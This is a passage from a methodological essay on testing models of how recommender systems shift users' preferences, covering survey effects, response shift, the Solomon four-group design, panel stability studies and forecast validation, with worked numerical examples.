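| Preregistered | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The preregistered trials deserve the most weight because they included over half of all the participants, and because Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the literature as a whole. A single questionnaire probably has little effect on most people's health behaviour. But the results varied a good deal between trials, and even a small effect could spoil a test of a preference-dynamics model. The five new feed algorithms tested by Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation by only 0.027 standard deviations, and the interval for the preregistered trials includes survey effects larger than that.

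Asking people about videos may also have a relatively large effect on what they watch, because Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that is easy to perform, and tapping on a different video is very easy. It is unclear how long such effects last. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later, so a survey in January could affect one in December. However, the alcohol trials that Miles and colleagues combined had an average effect of 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

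Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, report five field experiments that compared surveyed people with unsurveyed people or varied the frequency of surveys. In the three health experiments, surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, surveys had no detectable effect on borrowing. De Bresser (2014) points out in *Can Survey Participation Alter Saving Behavior?* that the later outcomes did not rely on people's own reports, so the surveys had changed what people did as well as what they said.

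Randomisation does not always solve this problem. In one of these experiments, frequent surveys about diarrhoea biased the estimated benefit of cleaner water at the source. A plausible explanation is that the questions prompted families to treat their water at home, which left less illness for the cleaner source to prevent. Surveying the treatment and control groups equally often would not remove this kind of bias.

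### Scales that shift and ratings that follow the screen

Even if surveys didn't change Nora's tastes and habits, she might not use the rating scale consistently all year. In January, she compares herself with her friends and rates her interest in politics at 60. By December, she has watched hundreds of videos by people who think about little besides politics. Compared with them, 60 still seems about right to her, although she likes politics much more than she did in January. This is response shift, a change in how a person understands or uses a rating scale. It can hide a real change in preference, as it does here, or create the appearance of one.

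Random assignment doesn't remove response shift when the system causes it. Users with a random feed see fewer such commentators, so their idea of a keen follower of politics changes less. The same doubt applies to the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which ratings of relationship-seeking chatbots fell from session to session. People may have liked the chatbots less or come to expect more of them.

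A designer can look for response shift by asking people in both surveys to rate the same described person, such as someone who watches one political video a week. If Nora rates that person's interest at 50 in January and 35 in December, her scale has probably moved by about 15 points. Correcting her own ratings for this shift works only if she judges the described person by the standard she applies to herself. The designer can also ask her in December to rate her January interest afresh, but people's memories of their old tastes are unreliable. Asking her to choose between particular videos avoids the scale, but interpreting her answers then requires a choice model.

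Some recommenders distort ratings more directly, by displaying a prediction of how much the user will like an item. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers randomly raised or lowered this prediction. Raising it by one star raised people's ratings by about 0.35 stars, even when they had just watched or heard the item. The effect appeared with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. In an experiment where people paid real money for songs, an extra predicted star raised the price they would pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

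When people see a model's prediction before they rate something, their ratings move toward it, which makes a wrong model look more accurate than it is. Suppose Nora would give a video 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and the model wrongly predicts 4. If the app displays the 4, she gives the video about 3.35. The model then appears to be off by 0.65 stars instead of 1, so a designer who checks it against these ratings will underestimate its error by about a third. The distortion can also differ between groups, since a random feed may have no personal prediction to show.

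Changing how predicted ratings are displayed helps only a little. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a test of seven formats, none of which eliminated the effect, although graphics produced less of it than numbers. Lists of recommended items without ratings caused no discernible bias, so an app like Nora's may avoid the bias if it never displays a predicted score. The designer could also hide the predictions from survey respondents, or wait before surveying them. Adomavicius and colleagues found little research on whether the bias lasts a day, a week or a month, so it is unclear how long the wait should be.

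### The Solomon four-group design

The platform can find out whether a January survey affected the December results by not giving the January survey to some people. In the Solomon four-group design, researchers randomly choose who gets a treatment and, separately, who takes an early survey, then survey everyone at the end. Suppose the December averages for interest in politics are as follows.

| | Deployed system | Holdout | Apparent effect of system |
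|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed in January and December | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Surveyed in December only | 56 | 52 | 4 |
| **Difference made by January survey** | **+4** | **−2** | **+6** |

The system seems to raise interest in politics by 10 points with the January survey and by 4 without it, so the survey added 6 points to the apparent effect. The 4-point estimate is the relevant one for a designer who wants to know how the system affects ordinary users, because hardly any of them take a survey in January.

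A recommender could easily produce such a result. Questions about politics may prompt people to click on a few political videos. The deployed system then recommends more, which may strengthen their interest in politics, while a random feed doesn't respond to clicks. In the holdout group, the questions might even make people notice how little of their feed interests them.

The distortion cancels out in a comparison of randomly assigned groups if the survey shifts the average answer by the same amount in both. Miles and colleagues note that trials usually assume this. The assumption fails when the survey's effect depends on the system, as in the table, or when the survey makes more people quit one version of the app than the other. It can also fail when many people in one group are already near the top of the scale and have no room to move up.

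A survey distortion that cancels when two groups are compared is still a problem for a model of natural change. Suppose everyone starts at an average of 48 and the January survey adds 3 points in both groups, so that by December the people surveyed in January average 59 with the system and 55 in the holdout. The difference of 4 points is the system's correct effect. Holdout members surveyed only in December average 52. Random assignment means that they also started at about 48, so natural change was 4 points. The holdout members surveyed in January rose 7 points, 3 of which came from the survey.

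A model trained on the surveyed holdout users will therefore predict that interest in politics naturally grows by 7 points, giving ordinary users a natural score of 55. These users average 56 with the deployed system, so the model's estimate of the induced shift is 1 point, when the true figure is 4. The model misses three-quarters of the system's influence, even though the randomised comparison whose control group it was trained on gave the correct result.

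The main drawback of the Solomon design is that it needs many people. Detecting a survey effect that differs between the groups means comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. With the same total number of people, the standard error is twice that of a simple comparison between the system and the holdout, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many people. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 6-point difference like the one in the table takes about 350 people in each of the four groups. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 35,000 in each. The designer also has no January answers from the people who weren't surveyed then, so cannot use them to reduce the noise in those people's December answers.

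### Asking different people, or asking less

A platform could avoid the effects of earlier surveys by drawing a fresh random sample each time and never asking anyone twice. This measures average natural change without panel conditioning, but it needs more people, because subtracting each panel member's January answers from their December ones removes much of the difference between individuals. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.56, as in the earlier example, fresh samples must be about 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as large as the panel to estimate the change as precisely.

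Fresh samples also don't show who changed, so testing a model that predicts whole preference paths still requires a panel. As with any holdout survey, the platform should draw every sample from its list of January accounts, including those of people who have since left.

The two methods work well together. If the main panel averages 55 in December and a fresh sample from the same January list averages 52, the earlier surveys, or dropout from the panel, have probably added about 3 points. A designer can subtract the 3 points from the panel's average, but cannot tell how much to subtract from each member's score.

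Someone who needs monthly measurements can randomise how often people answer. Suppose holdout users who have taken twelve earlier surveys average 58 in December, and those who have taken four average 54. Each survey seems to add half a point, and a straight line through the two results gives 52 for people with no earlier surveys. But Morwitz and colleagues found that asking once and asking repeatedly could push purchases in opposite directions, at least for people with little intention of buying. A straight line may therefore be badly wrong, so it is better to include some people who answer only in December. Splitting the panel leaves fewer people at each frequency, and those who take few surveys provide little information about the months in between.

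The lightest method is to place single questions in the feed, as Stray and colleagues did each week with one question drawn at random from five. A brief question interrupts people less than a full survey and can reach users who would ignore an invitation. The price is a noisier measure. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of five equally good questions with independent noise has a reliability of

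(5 × 0.5) / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

Replacing the five questions with one therefore requires surveying about 1.7 times as many people for the same precision. In-feed questions also miss anyone who has stopped using the app, and the answers may depend on the videos just above the question. Since the deployed system and the holdout show different videos, any such effect won't cancel when the two are compared.

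All these designs still depend on the final question, which everyone in the comparison answers. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people about their preferences influences how those preferences form. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are identical. If a user has no settled view of political videos until the December survey asks for one, the wording of the question helps create the answer. The Solomon design can't detect this, because it varies only the earlier survey. The platform can randomise the wording in December and see whether the estimate of natural change depends on it. If it does, the model's forecast needs to specify the wording of the question as well as the baseline.

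## Forecasts checked against later data, over months and years

Once a designer has chosen a baseline and the wording of a question, a forecast test works much as it does with a holdout group. The designer fits the model to data up to a cutoff date, registers its predictions where nobody can alter them, and compares those predictions with what people later choose or say.

It matters that the predictions are made before the outcomes are known. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) points out that people who "predict" a past year already know what else happened in it, so the exercise mostly tests their explanations. A designer who models last year's preferences will likewise have some idea which version of the model will fit.

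The designer should also register a simple baseline, such as a forecast of no change. Suppose users' average liking for politics goes from 0.30 in January to 0.31 in December. A model that predicted 0.32 would be off by only 0.01, but so would the no-change forecast of 0.30.

### Same policy, later period, new policy

The easiest thing to forecast is a new choice under the policy that produced the training data. A designer might leave a tenth of last year's users out of the training data, then use the model to predict what they picked. Carroll and colleagues used this kind of choice-prediction error to compare choice models in simulation.

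Forecasting a later period is harder because the news and the catalogue will be different. The designer trains the model on data from January to June and uses it to predict July to December. Ungruh and colleagues' simulations of teenagers performed poorly on a long version of this test.

The hardest forecast is for a policy absent from the training data. Carroll and colleagues' method always requires such a forecast, because they want to estimate, before anyone deploys a recommender, how it would change people.

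A model can predict choices very well under the deployed system and still be useless for a new policy. Suppose that half of every user's feed is politics, and that average liking for politics starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.05 a month. One model attributes the rise to exposure and sets it at 0.1 times the share of politics in the feed. Another attributes it to natural drift of 0.05 a month, whatever the feed contains. Both match the observed rise, but for a random feed, which would be 10% politics, the first predicts a rise of 0.01 a month and the second still predicts 0.05.

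| | Exposure model | Drift model |
|---|---|---|
| Liking after a year with the deployed feed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Liking after a year with the random feed | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Induced shift | 0.48 | 0 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, and both would pass a test on new users or on the following months. Data from ten million more users wouldn't help the designer choose between them. That requires data on people whose feeds contain different amounts of politics for reasons unrelated to their tastes. The feeds in ordinary logs vary a lot, but mostly because the system shows more politics to people who already like it.

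A forecast for a new policy can still be easy if the policy resembles those in the training data. For example, if the training data come from feeds with 40% to 60% politics, a correct prediction for a feed with 45% is little evidence that the model can predict the effects of a feed with 10%. The test policy should therefore differ from the training data at least as much as the policy the model will have to handle in use. If the model is only meant to predict natural change under a random feed, that baseline needn't be new to it, because its training data can include some of the holdout users. Policies that nobody has deployed yet will still be new to the model.

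### The same comics in a different order

Some recommenders use standard multi-armed bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose from a set of options and learn which gives the highest average reward. These algorithms assume that each option's average reward stays fixed. In a recommender, the reward is the user's enjoyment, so they assume that the user's tastes don't change.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether tastes stay fixed, using people they recruited online. Each participant read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each from 1 to 9. One randomly chosen group of 40 people cycled through the five series, one comic at a time. Another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if tastes were fixed, their average ratings should have been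 about equal.

| Series | Everyone | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gags | +0.13 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Conservative politics | +0.45 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
| Office life | +0.05 | +0.55 | −0.65 |
| Liberal politics | +0.57 | +1.48 | −0.66 |

A positive number in the table means higher ratings in the mixed order. Across the whole sample, the difference was significant for the family series and both political ones. Light readers preferred the mixed order for every series, while heavy readers, who read comics daily, preferred the blocks. For the office series these differences almost cancelled out, so a designer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that order didn't matter.

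The light readers also show how a model can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. A model that learned their average ratings from the mixed order would predict well for new light readers who saw the cartoons in the same order. For light readers who saw the liberal cartoons in a block, it would predict ratings of those cartoons about a point and a half too high.

The subgroups contained only 16 to 23 people each, so the reversal needs to be replicated. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because Liu and colleagues resampled individual ratings as if one person's ten ratings of a series were independent. Lower ratings may also reflect fatigue rather than a change in taste, since people in the block order read all of the last series at the end of a half-hour session, when they were most tired. Liu and colleagues mention boredom as a limitation and suggest adding a random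 order as a baseline. Their result is good evidence against fixed ratings, but it can't show whether anyone liked political cartoons less the next day.

### Telling a lasting change from a passing one

Sociologists have followed people long enough to ask whether changes in their survey answers last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each panel answered the same questions three times, two years apart.

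They compare two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer *y* at time *t*:

- active updating: *y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>
- settled dispositions: *y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U* + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *v* is whatever influences the person at the time, such as the news. Under active updating, the influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. Under settled dispositions, the person returns to a stable tendency *U* when the influence passes.

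Two interviews can't separate these accounts. If someone rates their interest in politics at 40 and then at 60, they may have changed for good or may just have had an unusual week on either occasion. The accounts differ about the third interview. Active updating predicts 60, the latest answer. Settled dispositions predict 50, because the average of the two answers is the best available estimate of *U*. Kiley and Vaisey combine the predictions in one equation:

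E(*y*<sub>3</sub>) = *α* + *β*[*φ* *y*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *φ*) *y*<sub>1</sub>].

The weight *φ* is 0.5 if the two earlier answers are equally informative and approaches 1 if only the more recent one matters. *β* measures how well the two together predict the third.

Of the 183 survey measures, most had a *φ* between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 showed no evidence of lasting change. On one question, whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again at the third. If all the changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half, or 129, would have done so by chance.

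Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people as the number who showed lasting change, which looks too low. If *x* people changed for good and half of the others kept their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, so *x* is 37, which is still only 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that lasting change occurred in less than 1% of people for most questions and less than 5% for every question. It would be uncommon even if those figures were doubled. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* describes low rates of persistent change in adulthood as the general conclusion of this research.

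The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change in years when political leaders were also changing their positions. On 22 questions the amount of updating depended on age, and on most of those, people aged 30 or under updated more. Changes in churchgoing and party membership were more durable than changes in private opinions, perhaps because congregations and party registration help sustain them. The accounts people had followed on X may have worked in a similar way.

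The two accounts give different forecasts of what happens when a recommender's influence ends. Suppose the system has raised a group's average liking for politics from 0.3 to 0.5, and nothing else is changing. The average returns to 0.3 under the baseline policy if dispositions are settled, but stays at 0.5 with active updating. A platform could check this by fitting the same equation to three surveys of a holdout group, although the result depends on the gap between surveys. A shift that takes a year to fade would look permanent in surveys two weeks apart and might not show up in surveys two years apart.

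#### Why these panels are not a clean baseline

These panels do not show that natural change is close to zero. The equation can't detect a change that everyone shares, because the intercept *α* absorbs it. If everyone's interest in politics rose by five points between interviews, *φ* would be unaffected, but a model of average natural change would have to predict that rise. Random errors in people's answers push *φ* towards 0.5, so they may hide some lasting change. Panel conditioning may also make people look more settled than they are.

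The questions were mostly about issues like abortion, race and government spending. Kiley and Vaisey say they can't draw conclusions from their data about tastes in music, for example. A liking for cooking videos is probably closer to a taste in music than to a view on abortion.

The panels are also an imperfect comparison for people who already use algorithmic feeds. These feeds spread during the study, and nobody randomly assigned participants to use or avoid them, so the recorded changes mix natural change with any influence from the feeds. An earlier panel would avoid that influence but would also leave out other present-day conditions. Even a perfect record of people who had never used a recommender wouldn't describe Nora after a year with one, because her starting point is different.

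### How well experts forecast a year ahead

A designer might rely on expert knowledge of how people change instead of such data. In 2020, the Forecasting Collaborative tested this kind of knowledge by giving 86 teams of social scientists 39 months of American data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams registered a forecast for each of the next twelve months. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, received the latest data and made forecasts for the remaining six months.

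The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple statistical rules: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past) and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly better than all three rules on one of the twelve measures, and no better than a sample of the general public on eight. In the second tournament, they were significantly better than all three rules on five measures, but on polarisation the straight-line trend had about half their error.

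Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Only one of the top teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second, which is a reason for designers to be cautious about trusting a model after one good year.

The pandemic made the year unusually hard to forecast. Some measures moved sharply in the pandemic's first months and then began returning to normal, so errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six. The tournaments covered national averages, including Americans' feelings about politics, which may be less steady than a platform's users' interest in cooking. But the designer has to forecast more than what will happen, which was all the scientists had to do, because the designer also needs to know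 how preferences would change under a policy that most users will never experience.

Nobody appears to have rerun the tournaments in a calmer period. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes four parallel studies in which psychologists did no better than laypeople. Those studies also concerned the pandemic, so they don't show how experts would do in ordinary times. In the meantime, it seems fair to require that any neural network used to forecast preferences be more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation.

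### Why a year is both too long and too short

Small errors are easier to detect once they have had time to grow. Suppose the error in a model's forecast of the induced shift grows by 0.01 standard deviations each month. Detecting it after one month would require about 157,000 people per group, by the sample-size formula for comparing a holdout group with users of the deployed system. After a year, the error would reach 0.12 standard deviations, and about 1,100 people per group would be enough.

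Errors needn't accumulate steadily, though. If preferences return towards a settled level, old errors may fade while new ones occur. The right-hand column of the table assumes that a fifth of the existing error disappears each month.

| Length of test | People per group if errors accumulate | People per group if a fifth fades each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 157,000 | 157,000 |
| 3 months | 17,400 | 26,400 |
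| 6 months | 4,400 | 11,500 |
| 12 months | 1,100 | 7,200 |
| 24 months | 270 | 6,300 |

When errors fade over time, the designer gains very little from waiting a second year. By then, the platform has also changed its ranking algorithm several times, so the model's forecast is about a version of the product that is no longer in use.

The set of users also changes over time. Sigerson and colleagues list the arrival of new users among the unsolved problems of long-term measurement. Suppose January's users still have an average liking for politics of 0.3 in December, but a fifth of December's users are newcomers with an average of 0.5. The platform's average rises to 0.34, although nobody's taste has changed. Kiley and Vaisey think that much cultural change happens this way, as younger generations replace older ones. A designer can avoid the confusion by following only the January accounts,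 but the result then describes a shrinking share of the platform's users.

Outside events are a harder problem, because surveying more people doesn't average them out. Suppose unforeseeable events typically move average interest in politics up or down by 0.05 standard deviations in a year, and the model also has a constant error of 0.03. A million survey answers would measure the year's total change almost exactly, but the designer couldn't separate the model's error from the effect of the events without data from more years. The same calculation, with years in place of people, gives 7.84 × 0.05² / 0.03², or about 22 yearly tests.

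Events that have the same effect on the holdout group and on users of the deployed system cancel out of the induced shift but remain part of natural change. Each year provides one test of a yearly forecast of natural change.

### Getting more from each year

A platform could start a new holdout cohort every three months and follow each one for a year. After the first year, one test would finish every quarter. The tests wouldn't be independent, because cohorts that start in January and April overlap for nine months. The main advantage of staggering the cohorts is that the same event reaches each one at a different point in its year.

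The General Social Survey's overlapping panels show why this is useful, because an analyst with only the 2008–2012 panel might have mistaken a change of president for a change in people's dispositions. Kiley and Vaisey found the strongest sign of lasting change in a question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch. In the 2008–2012 panel, *φ* was 0.95, but the presidency had changed hands between the first and second interviews, so people were rating a different administration. In the 2010–2014 panel, which had one president throughout, *φ* was only 0.57. In the 2006–2010 panel, the presidency changed hands between the second and third interviews, and the first two answers barely predicted the third.

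#### Interim predictions

The designer can also register a forecast for every month instead of only for December. Suppose a model predicts a steady rise from 48 to 50 over the year. If interest climbs to 60 before a November election and falls back to 50 in December, the model's final figure is right, but it has missed the large rise and fall. The twelve monthly forecasts are not independent tests, however, since a model that is too high in March will probably be too high in April.

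*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a check that would suit monthly forecasts. It compares language models' accounts of how countries' values have changed against data from the international World Values Survey. It then shuffles the order of the changes in each account and repeats the comparison. If the shuffled version fits about as well as the original, the model has captured the general direction but not the timing. The models usually got the broad direction right, but all four overstated the change in countries whose values had moved little. A preference-dynamics model with the same fault would count some of a recommender's influence as natural change if both moved people in the same direction.

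Some of the information a model needs won't exist when the designer makes the forecast. Nobody knows in January which videos users will see in July. The designer can register a frozen copy of the model and give it the July logs when they arrive, which tests the rule for preference change without anyone having to predict the catalogue. The designer has to specify beforehand which inputs the model will receive. Otherwise, the designer could easily blame a bad forecast on some event and add that event to the model afterwards.

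#### When to stop

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Twelve monthly checks of a perfect model, each on a fresh sample and with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% threshold by twelve brings the overall chance back below 5%, but each check then needs about 75% more people to keep the same chance of detecting a real error.

Whether to stop a test early should depend on the results so far. A designer can reasonably withdraw a model in March if its error is already well over the limit, but a small error in March is no reason to pass it, because the error may still be growing. If a model fails, it makes sense to keep surveying the holdout group, since the replacement model will need the rest of the year's data.

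#### When to test again

A model's passing result in a validation test goes out of date, and data from the Forecasting Collaborative can be used to measure how quickly. Some teams forecast November 2020 to April 2021 twice, first in May 2020 and again in the autumn with six more months of data. Their average error fell by about a fifth, from 2.54 to 1.99, on the organisers' scale, where 1 is the typical error of a "same as last month" rule on the historical data.

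A platform could make the same comparison by keeping a frozen copy of January's model, retraining another copy in July, and testing both on data from the next six months. If the frozen copy does much worse, a yearly test is too infrequent. The platform should also test again after any major change to the recommender or its users. But the retrained copy won't have a year-long test until the following July, so the platform will always be choosing between an older model with a year-long record and a newer one without.
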